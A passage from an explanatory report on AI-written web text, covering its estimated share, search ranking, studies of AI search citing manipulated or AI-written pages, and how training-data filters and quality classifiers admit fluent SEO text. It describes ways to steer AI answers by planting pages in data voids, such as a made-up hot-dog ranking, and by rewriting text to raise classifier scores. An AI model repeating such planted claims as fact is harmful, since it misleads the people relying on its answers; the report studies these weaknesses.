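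The 24% estimate is also less certain than its published range of 22.9% to 24.4% implies. Visokay and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates the share of AI text and the detectors' error rates together. A detector may flag more pages because AI text has become more common or because it wrongly flags more of the newer human text, and the data can't fully separate the two. The researchers assumed that the error rates changed once, after 2021. Fifteen versions of the model with this assumption put the share between 22.3% and 24.2%. In a small trial, they let the false alarm rate change gradually instead, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed.

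The second detector, Binoculars, did little to settle the question. In the most recent archives, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged. Given what He and Govindan found about Binoculars and newer models, this gap probably reflects Binoculars' weaknesses more than Pangram's. The model also puts the AI share at about 2% in December 2021, when there was hardly any AI text on the web, so it may still be counting some human pages as AI-written. The true share of all pages could plausibly be between a tenth and a quarter, but every version of the analysis that lets the share change over time shows a steep rise.

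### Where the text is

The two studies agree much better about which parts of the web contain the most AI text.

| Pages on | Visokay and colleagues | Bestvater and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | about 9% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | about 1% |
| .gov | 5.8% | about 1% |

AI text is more common on English pages and on long pages, and .com domains have more of both than some other domains. Visokay and colleagues therefore also compared the domains as if each had the same mix of languages, page lengths and links. The gap between .com and .gov narrowed only from about 24 points to 19. Universities and government bodies may have stricter publishing rules, and they have less to gain from a few extra visitors.

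Visokay and colleagues also sorted domains by PageRank. On the most linked domains, which include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. On the least linked 90% of domains, many of which belong to small businesses and local groups, the share was 27.5%. The most linked domains hold a few per cent of the pages but about 30% of the total PageRank. Someone who reaches pages by following links would therefore see less AI text than the overall figure of 24% suggests.

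Some AI-written text is on sites that people used to write themselves. Researchers He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites that had at least four pages from before ChatGPT's release and four from after. On 14% of them, the newer pages looked clearly more like AI text than the older ones. When they shuffled the pages' dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a change. One site about employee benefits kept the same author's name and topics, but its later articles were more formulaic and about a fifth shorter.

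Estimates are less certain for pages in other languages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17.0% of pages with no English contained AI text, but other versions of their model gave figures from 13.3% to 18.4%. They had only one detector for these pages, and more than half of the pages were in languages for which they had no test texts.

### What searchers find

How much AI text affects searchers depends partly on how high search engines rank it. In He and Govindan's how-to searches on Bing, 43.8% of queries had at least one top-ten result from a mostly AI-written site, and 63.5% had one in the top twenty.

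These percentages can be much higher than the share of results that come from AI-written sites, because a query counts if even one of its ten results does. If each result independently has the same chance *p* of coming from an AI-written site, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 43.8% when *p* is about 5.6%. But He and Govindan could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites in the results, mainly because many had too few suitable pages, so they must have missed some AI-written ones. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly AI-written.

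Bing showed little sign of demoting these AI-written sites. Their median position in its results was 12, compared with 11 for human-written sites, and they appeared about as often per site.

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* is more reassuring about Google. The agency collected the first two pages of results for 31,493 queries in June 2025 and classified 14% of the articles in them as mostly written by AI. Among articles in first place, the share was only 7%. For queries that returned both kinds of article, it picked one of each at random, and the human-written ones tended to rank higher. AI-written articles made up 18% of those cited by ChatGPT and the same share of those cited by Perplexity, an AI search service.

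In Graphite's own test, its detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of AI-written ones. Correcting for these errors lowers the 14% to about 10%, and the 7% in first place to about 3%. This correction assumes that the error rates are the same for articles that rank highly, which Graphite did not check.

Graphite contrasts the 14% AI-written share of articles in Google's results with its finding that AI writes about half of new articles, and concludes that AI-written articles largely do not appear in Google. But search results also include older articles, so this contrast exaggerates how much Google filters out. Even in Graphite's sample, which goes back only to 2020, more than a quarter of the articles predate ChatGPT. A fair test would compare AI-written and human-written articles of the same age.

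The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. About one in seven of the sites that He and Govindan could classify on Bing was mostly AI-written, as were about one in seven of the articles Graphite found on Google. Their findings on ranking differ, but they used different search engines and queries, and one classified whole sites while the other classified single articles. Google may really be better than Bing at demoting AI-written pages.

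Even then, Google may not be detecting AI. Visokay and colleagues found AI text mostly on sites with few links, which search engines rank lower regardless of who writes them. If the hose page's owner replaced a human-written article with an AI-written one of the same quality, neither study shows whether the page would rank lower. Graphite acknowledges that isolating the effect of any one factor on ranking is hard.

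### Is AI-written text worse?

Many people think AI is making the web worse. In surveys of about 300 American adults each, Dolezal and colleagues found that 83% agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing as AI text spread. Majorities also agreed that they were seeing more false information, that the range of ideas was shrinking and that online writing was becoming artificially cheerful.

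The researchers then tested these beliefs on websites first archived between August 2022 and May 2025. They grouped the sites into 33 monthly samples, estimated the share of AI-written text in each sample, and checked whether months with more AI text also differed in other ways. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| As AI text increased, did | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
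|---|---|---|
| pages become more similar in meaning? | 0.47 | Yes |
| more pages have a positive tone? | 0.56 | Yes |
| more factual claims turn out false? | −0.19 | No |
| pages become more similar in style? | 0.24 | No |
| pages contain fewer links? | −0.12 for number of links | No |
| text become more repetitive? | −0.02 | No |

A correlation across months can't show that AI caused a change. AI text became more common throughout the period, so anything else that rose or fell steadily would correlate with it. If the Internet Archive had gradually collected more shop pages, for example, the average tone would have become more positive even if no shop used AI.

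Comparing the pages directly provides somewhat better evidence. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages scored an average of 0.70 for positive tone, compared with 0.34 for the others. If human writing stayed the same, an increase in AI text from nothing to 35% of new sites would raise the overall average to about 0.47. But AI text is most common on commercial sites, where the writing was positive in tone long before ChatGPT. A stronger test would compare AI-written and human-written pages of the same kind, such as two hose reviews.

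The researchers converted each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. They found a real but small difference. Similarity was 33% higher among AI-written pages than among the others, at 0.070 compared with 0.053, on a scale where two identical pages would score 1. Two random AI-written pages still had almost nothing in common. The study compared pages on all subjects together, so it doesn't show whether variety shrinks more among pages on a single subject, where a reader would notice it.

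The lack of a significant result for accuracy is weak evidence that accuracy held up. Fifty people each checked five articles, with up to five claims per article. That makes at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month if they were evenly spread, and at most 38 claims a month. Suppose 5% of claims are false on human-written pages and 10% on AI-written pages. With AI writing 35% of pages, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 6.75%. The checkers would then find two or three false claims a month instead of about two, a difference that random variation would easily hide.

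The result for style is similarly inconclusive. With 33 months of data, a correlation must be above about 0.34 to count as significant. The correlation for style was 0.24, which is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.5. The measure is also crude. It compares which three-character sequences appear near the start of each page, and two writers with very different voices will share many of these because they both write in English. Bestvater and colleagues' word counts suggest that some habits of style did spread. The formula "it's not just X, it's Y" became almost three times as common between early 2023 and early 2026, but remained rare.

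A page's usefulness also depends on much more than factual accuracy. Dolezal and colleagues checked only specific claims, such as dates and statistics, and excluded opinions and vague statements. An AI-written page about garden hoses could pass this check by giving the correct length and price of ten hoses, even if nobody had tried any of them. People paid to write for content farms often hadn't tried the products they wrote about either, so whether AI has made the web worse depends partly on what its text replaces. Readers lose out when an AI-written page replaces an expert's product test, but the page may be no worse than a three-dollar article by someone who had never used the hoses.

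## What happens when AI answers are built on manipulated search results?

Readers given a list of ten links can decide for themselves whom to believe. If the invented hose page ranks fourth, a shopper can see who published it, notice that every hose has a shop link, and try the other nine results. AI search makes most of these choices before the shopper sees anything. It selects the pages, picks claims from them and writes everything up in the same tone, so "Verdano is the best hose" sounds equally confident whether the claim comes from a laboratory that tested the hose or from someone who has never handled one.

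Most AI answers link to their sources, but those sources don't always support what the answers say. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

People now often see AI answers when they search. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries on Google in December 2025. An AI Overview appeared for 51.5% of the queries that best represent real searches. It appeared for only 17% of bare product names, but for 92% when the researchers turned the names into the kind of question content farms write for, such as which star projector is best for a small room.

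### Data voids

A planted page is most likely to rank high in search results when it has no competition. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) gave that name to search terms for which relevant pages are scarce, missing or deeply problematic. One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. Most of the first page of results came from weather sites and directories that automatically produce a page for every town. They judged that anyone could get a new page into those first results with a little SEO.

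Some data voids open suddenly when news breaks. In November 2017, a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, and people who had never heard of it began to search for its name. Within hours, manipulators on Twitter and Reddit had linked the attack to the left-wing Antifa movement, and the claim reached the first page of results. Reporters soon published corrections, but Golebiewski and boyd point out that even a headline denying a rumour can spread it.

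Manipulators can also fill the search results for an obscure phrase with their own pages and then encourage people to search for it. The maker of the Verdano hose could invent a feature called "spiral-lock weave", print the name on the box and publish the only pages that explain it. A shopper who asks an AI search service whether spiral-lock weave is worth the money would get an answer based on the maker's advertising.

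Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, showed how little work it takes to manipulate AI answers. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes posting an article on a personal website that ranked Germain first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The article cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, both ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that the topic was easy to dominate because almost nobody had searched for it. During the Scientific American interview, the host searched for traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, whom Germain had also made up, and Google's AI Overview described them as real.

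Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried and failed to take the hot-dog title with an article about a later contest in Paris. Germain thinks she failed mainly because there was no longer a void to fill. Other pages had by then mentioned the first ranking, including a BBC article that repeated it while explaining that it was false.

Like the Apollo-9 broadcast in China, these trials used subjects nobody else had written about, so they don't show how much one page can change the answer to a question such as "best headphones". Germain says companies do manipulate answers about health products and retirement accounts. He also mentions an unnamed study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best of something, cited a list in which a company ranked itself first about 44% of the time.

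A question can also be a void because the answer doesn't exist yet. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won, and the AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said he had won. Perhaps the AI Overview repeated the joke because no other page answered the question as worded.

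Chatbots have been tested on a larger scale with political propaganda. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of their answers. The next month, Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited Pravda warned that the claim was unverified or disputed.

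The choice of questions explains much of the gap between these results. All 34 answers that cited Pravda responded to very specific questions, which Alyukov and colleagues had either taken from NewsGuard or modelled on stories that only Pravda carried. No answer to the three questions about widely debunked claims cited Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that gaps in reliable coverage, rather than deliberate manipulation, explain the citations. But the two explanations overlap, because someone can manipulate answers by filling those gaps. Their results are better evidence against the broader fear that publishing falsehoods in bulk changes what chatbots say about well-covered events.

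### When AI-written pages outnumber the rest

Most questions are covered by many web pages, so a weak page must compete with others. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), who work for the search company Naver, tested what happens as AI-written pages make up a growing share of the competing pages. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from a public test collection and downloaded ten pages for each from Google's results. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote 20 more pages per question. Instructed to act as an SEO specialist, it merged random selections of the real pages and included their distinctive keywords.

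The researchers added these pages one at a time, until they made up 20 of the 30 pages available for each question. They compared two ways of choosing the top ten pages, the word-matching formula BM25 and GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano then wrote an answer from those ten pages, and a larger model, GPT-5-mini, checked it against the known answer.

In a second experiment, the added pages were deliberately misleading. GPT-5-nano drafted them without seeing the real pages, then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones.

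| Added pages as a share of all pages | SEO pages in BM25's top ten | SEO pages in the model's top ten | False pages in BM25's top ten | False pages in the model's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.09% |

In the last row, picking pages at random would fill 67% of the top ten with SEO pages, so the number of SEO pages explains much of the 80%. The rankers still favoured these pages. With BM25, an AI-written page had a 40% chance of reaching the top ten, compared with 19% for a real page.

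Accuracy hardly changed as the share of SEO pages rose from zero to 67%. It went from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the model as ranker. Yu and colleagues consider this stability deceptive. They use "retrieval collapse" to mean a process in which AI-written pages first crowd out other sources while answers still look good, and then low-quality or malicious pages enter the results.

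However, the SEO pages were better than the pages they displaced. GPT-5-mini judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the originals, probably because a page that merges several others is more likely to contain the answer. If the pages in BM25's final top ten were typical, about 64% of them were correct, up from 52% at the start. This steady accuracy is therefore weak evidence that answers would stay accurate if the new pages were worse than the old ones, as content-farm pages may well be.

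The new pages also contained few independent facts, since GPT-5-nano had built them from the same ten originals. Eight of them making the same claim about a hose would be much like eight forum comments from one person. If two of the originals shared a mistake, the merged pages could repeat it many times, and a model that checked for agreement between pages would find many that agreed. Yu and colleagues warn about this loss of diversity, but they counted AI-written pages without measuring how much the pages differed.

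The ranking was also much simpler than a real search engine's. Both rankers scored pages by their text alone, ignoring links, clicks and site reputation, and the SEO pages had keywords chosen to suit these rankers. AI-written pages made up as much as two thirds of the pool, far above the roughly one in seven that researchers found on Bing and Google. Yu and colleagues warn of a self-reinforcing cycle, but their experiment didn't include one, because the model merged only the original pages and never its own earlier work.

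False pages did much worse. Even BM25 gave them far fewer places than chance would have, perhaps because GPT-5-nano had written them without the originals and they shared fewer words with the questions. When the model did the ranking, it excluded almost all of them. When BM25 did include some, they never made up more than 0.5% of the citations in the model's answers.

Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6% as the false pages accumulated, which the researchers treat as damage. But with the model as ranker, accuracy fell by 1.8 points and then rose again. That fall came after five false pages had joined the pool, when almost none had reached the top ten. Accuracy can therefore change by about two points when the evidence is almost unchanged, and the 2.6-point drop with BM25 is only slightly larger.

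The model's resistance to false pages may also depend on the questions. GPT-5-nano had probably learned many of the answers in training, and every question came with ten real pages for comparison. A model can detect a wrong date for a famous event because it conflicts with what the model learned in training, but nothing in that training would contradict a page about the invented Verdano hose. The results are therefore encouraging for well-documented facts, but they don't show whether a language model can protect readers in a data void.

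### Do ranking programs prefer AI-written text?

Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers are biased towards text written by language models. Neural retrievers are search programs that compare the meanings of queries and pages, as Google's RankEmbed does. If the bias is general, the owner of the hose page could raise its ranking just by having a language model rewrite it.

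The new experiment can't confirm this. Its SEO pages were AI-written, but they also contained more correct answers and more of the right keywords. BM25, which is not neural, favoured them about as much as the language model did. The language model then rejected nearly all the false pages, although those were also AI-written. A cleaner test would compare two versions of a page that differ in style but have the same facts and keywords.

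Grossman and colleagues note that studies reporting such a preference gave the system a limited set of documents, not the whole web. Results from the live web showed no such preference in Bing (He and Govindan) or Google (Graphite), although links and site reputation could be outweighing it.

### Which pages AI search cites

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) checked how often AI search cites AI-written pages. They submitted 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Most were questions people had actually asked AI systems, such as whether two medicines are safe together. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted text from 73% of these pages and ran it through Pangram's commercial detector, which flagged 16% as AI-written.

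The reported share of flagged pages was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is too low because its denominator is all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those the researchers could not read. If 73% of the pages it cited were readable, as in the whole sample, its share would be about 10%.

Pangram made no mistakes on 400 test texts, half of them human-written. If AI wrote all 105 articles tested from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, Pangram missed 31% of them. If it misses 31% of AI-written pages in general and never flags human writing, the true share of AI-written pages is about 23%. If it also wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written pages, as Pangram's open model did on old English web pages, the share is about 18%.

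Allaham and Diakopoulos did not run the same questions on an ordinary search engine, so they can't say whether AI search cites more AI-written pages than ordinary search would return. Their figure of 16% is close to the 14% Graphite measured among articles in Google's results, but Graphite used different questions. They also didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate. Some were on respectable sites, including a US government archive of medical papers.

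Most of the AI-written sources came from rarely cited sites. The 25 most cited sites, led by Wikipedia, received 24% of all citations but accounted for 3% of the AI-written pages. Two thirds of the sites with any flagged pages had exactly one. A service would therefore gain little from blocking a short list of bad sites, and would have to judge thousands of obscure pages individually.

Grossman and colleagues provide the missing comparison with ordinary search, though not for AI-written text. They compared Google's normal results, its AI Overviews and the sources Gemini 2.5 Flash cited for the same queries. They measured overlap by dividing the number of pages two lists shared by the number of distinct pages across both. The average overlap between normal results and AI Overviews was 0.18. Since each list had about nine pages, they typically had two or three in common. AI Overviews and Gemini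 overlapped even less, at 0.11, although Google makes both.

Different sources need not be worse ones. On another measure of overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list, Google's and Bing's normal results for a sample of queries were even less alike than Google's normal results and its AI Overviews. But the AI systems did use less popular sites:

| | Google's normal results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
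|---|---|---|---|
| Sources from the 1,000 most popular sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First-placed sources from those sites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Rated sources of medium or low credibility, for questions about politicians | 10.6% | 11.4% | 15.0% |

Both AI systems were also less likely to cite educational and government sites. This probably exposes them to more AI-written text, since Visokay and colleagues found it mainly on sites with few links. Still, few of the sites they cite seem to be outright junk. The AI systems were not significantly more likely to cite sites with security threats, and fewer than 1% of rated sources had low credibility. But only about half the sources for questions about politicians had ratings, and obscure sites are the least likely to be rated.

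### Aiming at the answer

Giving less popular sites a better chance helps a small, honest hose tester, but it also helps sellers of generative engine optimization (GEO). Laboratory studies of GEO commonly give a model a fixed set of pages, change the text of one, and check whether the answer makes more use of it. Some studies suggest that this works, but at least one casts doubt on it, and Grossman and colleagues call GEO's effectiveness contested. These experiments also skip a difficult step, because on the live web the system has to find the page first.

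Live systems can return different sources for the same query. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice at the same moment, the two lists of sources overlapped by 0.78 for normal results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. AI Overviews were also highly sensitive to trivial edits to the query, such as changing "what is" to "what's". A page that appears in one shopper's answer can therefore be missing from the next shopper's, which is another reason to doubt anyone selling a guaranteed position.

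A seller may do better by influencing pages that AI search already cites. Grossman and colleagues mention earlier research in which AI search relied heavily on third-party reviews for product questions, and suggest that small companies might benefit from investing in positive reviews. A company could do this honestly by sending its product to testers, or dishonestly by paying for praise.

### Can AI search also protect readers?

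A careful person with an hour to spare would open many links, compare them and discard the worst. AI search can do some of this in seconds. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that only a Turkish page had debunked. Few English speakers would have found the page on their own, but an AI system found it and summarised it in English.

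In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested how well six chatbots with web access correct falsehoods, using 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. Half of the questions presupposed the falsehood, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots corrected the falsehood about three quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did.

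That comparison favored the search engines in one way, because a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. A page with nine false links and one accurate link would pass. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their combined failure rate. With only 15 stories, a few unusual ones could also shift the result.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the links. Google's summaries corrected most of the falsehoods. Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions, and when they did, they failed to correct most of the falsehoods. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers still offered useful context and links. NPR's findings suggest that people should not judge all AI search by one product, especially since the summaries reach people who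 only wanted links.

Even the better systems depend on the sources they find. Claude, one of the six chatbots, cited state-aligned sources more often in the answers where it failed to debunk the falsehood. In a working paper that NPR describes, the political scientist Morgan Wack found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Golebiewski and boyd argued in 2018 that the remedy for a data void is to publish good pages, because new bad ones can replace any that a search engine removes. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about them.

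Web access can make chatbots less likely to decline a question. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard found that chatbots began answering all of its test questions as they added web search. Some answers improved, but the chatbots repeated more falsehoods during breaking news, when reliable reports are still scarce. AI systems would avoid many of these mistakes, including the hot-dog ranking, if they disclosed when they had found only one doubtful page.

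### What happens to the people who write original pages?

AI search depends on people continuing to write good pages. Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* contrasts ordinary search engines, which guide readers to news sites, with AI search, which repackages the information and cuts off visits to its source. Sadeddine and colleagues describe the older arrangement as an exchange in which publishers let search engines copy their pages in return for visitors. If people read only the answer, commercial sites lose advertising income, newspapers find fewer subscribers, and Wikipedia has fewer readers to ask for donations. Sadeddine and colleagues fear that publishers will then write less or spend less on quality, eventually leaving AI systems with worse material.

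This argument rests on incentives rather than measurements, and the size of the loss is uncertain. Germain says Google's AI Overviews have cut visits to other sites by as much as 70% for certain kinds of searches, but gives no source for the figure.

A fall in visits hurts honest testers first and content farms later, while companies that pay for mentions may gain. Suppose a site spends $1,000 on testing ten hoses and earns 5 cents per visit. With 30,000 visits it makes a profit of $500, but if AI answers take half of these visits, it loses $250 and has no reason to test hoses next year. The thousand one-cent pages in the earlier example cost $10 and earned $25. With half the visits they would earn $12.50 and remain profitable, though a loss of more than 60% would put their owner out of business too. The maker of the Verdano hose loses nothing, because it only needs the AI answer to name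 its brand.

Publishers can negotiate payment, as News Corp did in a deal with OpenAI worth an estimated $250 million over five years, but Sadeddine and colleagues doubt that small sites could make such agreements with every AI company. Publishers can also refuse access. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that appeared repeatedly in Google's normal results and AI Overviews but never among Gemini's sources. All of them used robots.txt to block Google-Extended, the setting that controls whether Gemini may train on a site or base answers on it. This explains at least some of Gemini's tendency to cite less popular sites. Sites that block Google-Extended also appeared less often in AI Overviews than in normal results, even though Google says the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews. The researchers could not explain this difference.

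One of the 21 was Consumer Reports, which tests products. As long as its block remains, Gemini cannot base an answer about garden hoses on those tests, but it can still use the page by someone who hasn't tested any hoses.

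## How does low-quality web text get into training data?

The hose page can also reach a language model through pretraining, without going through a search engine. Whether it gets into the training data depends on the pipeline, the series of programs that developers use to filter archived web pages.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents such a pipeline in detail. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, used the pipeline to build the training text for its language model Olmo 3, starting from 104 Common Crawl archives, the latest from the end of 2024.

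| Step | Documents left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting archives | 252.6 billion | |
| Blocklist, rules on form, language check | 38.8 billion | 84.6% |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 14% of the text |
| Selection by topic and quality score | 3.15 billion | 67% |

About one document in 80 survived, but that figure overstates how strict the filtering was, because the archives hold many copies of the same page from different months and the first step removes every page that isn't in English. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 37% of the longer pages in Common Crawl contain no English.

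### Which pages Common Crawl collects

Common Crawl copies only part of the web. A typical crawl lasts about two weeks, and since 2019 the average crawl has captured 2.74 billion pages. The crawler can't reach pages behind a login, inside an app or on sites that block it. It also doesn't open pages in a browser, so it gets little text from pages that load their content with scripts, as He and Govindan point out. A content farm's plain articles are therefore easier to collect than most posts on a social network.

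Common Crawl favors domains that are well connected in the web's network of links when it decides which sites to visit and how many pages to take from each. This gives spammers another reason to build links, even if few of them have training data in mind. According to Visokay and colleagues, Common Crawl has changed its crawling policy to combat link spam, and it does not crawl link-farm domains that have no outgoing links.

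A program then extracts the readable text from each page's code. This step removes some of the best evidence that the hose page is not an independent review. A visitor can see ten shop links and a column of advertisements, but extraction usually keeps a link's words, such as "check price", and drops its address.

### Rules about form

The first filters test simple properties of a page. The Allen Institute removed pages hosted on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. It then removed pages that were very short or very long, contained too many symbols or too few letters, had heavily repeated text, or used common spam phrases. It also used a language classifier to select the English pages.

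Such rules work well against crude spam. A page that repeats "garden hose" two hundred times fails the repetition test, and a page of mostly links fails because it has too little prose. The blocklist stops known spam sites, but a spammer can move to a new domain. An article that a language model wrote in complete sentences has the form of ordinary prose, so it passes these rules.

Data from He and Govindan suggest that the rules are lenient. They cleaned their own sample of web pages with the quality rules of *Dolma* (2024), an earlier open training dataset. These rules drop lines without closing punctuation, then reject pages that repeat themselves heavily, use few of the most common English words, or have too many lines that are bulleted or end in an ellipsis. Of the English pages in their Common Crawl sample that were long enough to test, only about 15% failed.

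He and Govindan also classified a site only if at least 15 of its pages had passed every filter. All of the mostly AI-written sites they found, including the 32 with links to members of the SAPE network, therefore had at least 15 pages that met Dolma's rules. This shows that the rules let in pages from thousands of such sites, but not what share of AI-written pages passes, because sites whose pages failed were not counted.

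The Allen Institute had one rule aimed directly at SEO, but applied it only to the academic PDFs it collected separately. It removed a PDF if spam or SEO keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words.

### Removing copies

Copying is the cheapest way to produce pages, and the next three steps are effective against it. The first removes exact duplicates. Many of these are probably repeated captures of the same legitimate page, so the 67% figure does not measure spam.

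The second looks for documents that are nearly the same. Suppose a farm publishes a 1,000-word hose article for 200 towns and changes only the town's name, which appears five times. A program can compare two versions by listing every sequence of five consecutive words in each, 996 in all. Each mention of the town affects five sequences, so 25 differ and 971 match. The overlap is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences in either version:

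971 / (971 + 25 + 25) = 95%

The Allen Institute deduplicated its PDFs with settings that target pairs of documents with at least 75% overlap. At that threshold, only one of the 200 hose articles would remain.

If a language model instead rewrites the article for each town so that every tenth word differs, half of the five-word sequences contain a changed word. The two versions then share 498 sequences and each has 498 of its own, so the overlap is only a third. If the other versions differ from one another as much, all 200 survive, although they make the same claims. Removing copies therefore stops a spammer from repeating the same text, but the spammer can still repeat an opinion by rewording it.

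When the institute found near-copies among its web pages, it kept the one that Common Crawl had captured most recently. If a content farm had copied a newspaper's review, the institute could have kept the farm's version instead of the original. The model would then learn almost the same words, plus anything the farm had added.

The third step removes repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or about 80 English words, while keeping at least one copy of each. This gets rid of menus, footers and disclaimers that appear on many pages. In Dolma, a similar step that compared paragraphs marked 19.1% of the characters in the web text for removal.

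### What a quality classifier rewards

Developers then score the remaining pages with a quality classifier, a small program trained on examples to pick out preferred pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compares ways of building training datasets, found that filtering with such models was key to a good dataset. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) applied the *DataComp-LM* classifier to 72 billion tokens (words and word fragments) and kept 7.2 billion, or 10%. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a 15-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl and a 1.3-trillion-token subset of educational pages, about 9% of the whole.

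A classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles the good examples its designers chose. *Gaperon* (2025) explains that the DataComp-LM classifier learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from two kinds of text: instructions and answers generated by language models, and high-scoring posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used the same kinds of examples and added two collections of chatbot conversations, so three of its four sources of good examples contain text written by language models. A page may therefore score well partly because it reads like a chatbot's answer, which would help an AI-written hose page. This is an inference from the examples, and the size of any advantage is unknown.

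*Gaperon* provides clearer evidence that a text's form affects how classifiers score it. The paper mixed questions from two standard AI tests into a large web corpus and scored everything with several classifiers. The DataComp-LM classifier ranked all of the questions in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% of documents would therefore make test questions that had leaked onto the web about 20 times as common in the training data as in the original corpus. The classifier wasn't built to find test questions, but its examples of good text also consist of questions and clear answers, and many SEO articles have the same format.

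To build the classifier for FineWeb's educational subset, the developers instead had a large language model rate sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate those ratings, because running the large one on billions of pages would cost too much. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this classifier and two similar ones. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation.

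The rewritten versions scored 0.30 to 0.43 points higher on average, and with FineWeb's classifier, scores rose in all 26 subject areas checked. At the usual threshold of 3, each classifier rejected the original but accepted the rewritten version for roughly 5% to 7% of documents. That is a lot for filters meant to accept only a small share of the web.

Some of the increase may be justified, since a page with less clutter and a clearer structure could be better training data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also warn that automatic rewriting introduces errors, so their percentages are approximate. But changing a page's style doesn't correct its false claims, and the classifiers can't detect them.

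The researchers also asked people to rate 100 documents by the same criteria. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those from a large language model, so the small classifiers seem to have learned from model scores that were already too high. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting.

A program would need a test report or other independent evidence to check whether the Verdano hose outlasted nine others. A quality classifier scores one document at a time, and the three in this study take only 512 tokens, or about 400 words, as input. It can't determine who paid for the page or whether one company wrote two hundred others like it. Fluent SEO text passes these filters because they measure how a page is written, which its owner can improve very cheaply.

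The hose page might still fail an educational classifier, because these classifiers strongly favour some subjects, such as science, and a ranked list of products teaches very little. A content farm's article on how to repair a hose, or on the symptoms of an illness, would be more likely to pass.

### Mixing the final dataset

The Allen Institute sorted its web text into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 levels of quality, rather than applying one cut-off to every page. To decide how much of each topic to include, it trained many tiny language models on different mixtures and used their test results to predict the best mixture. The tests emphasised science, medicine, mathematics and programming. Within each topic, the institute favoured documents with higher quality scores and included some of them more than once.

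Ordinary web pages made up 76% of the final 5.9 trillion tokens. Academic PDFs made up 14%, computer code 7%, and mathematical web pages, which also come from Common Crawl, just under 3%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up only 0.04%.

This method measures the usefulness of text by its effect on small models' test scores. Advice on garden hoses, for example, gets a larger share of the training data if it helps those models answer the test questions. Whether the advice is honest matters only if one of the questions depends on it.

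### How a filter can raise the share of AI-written text

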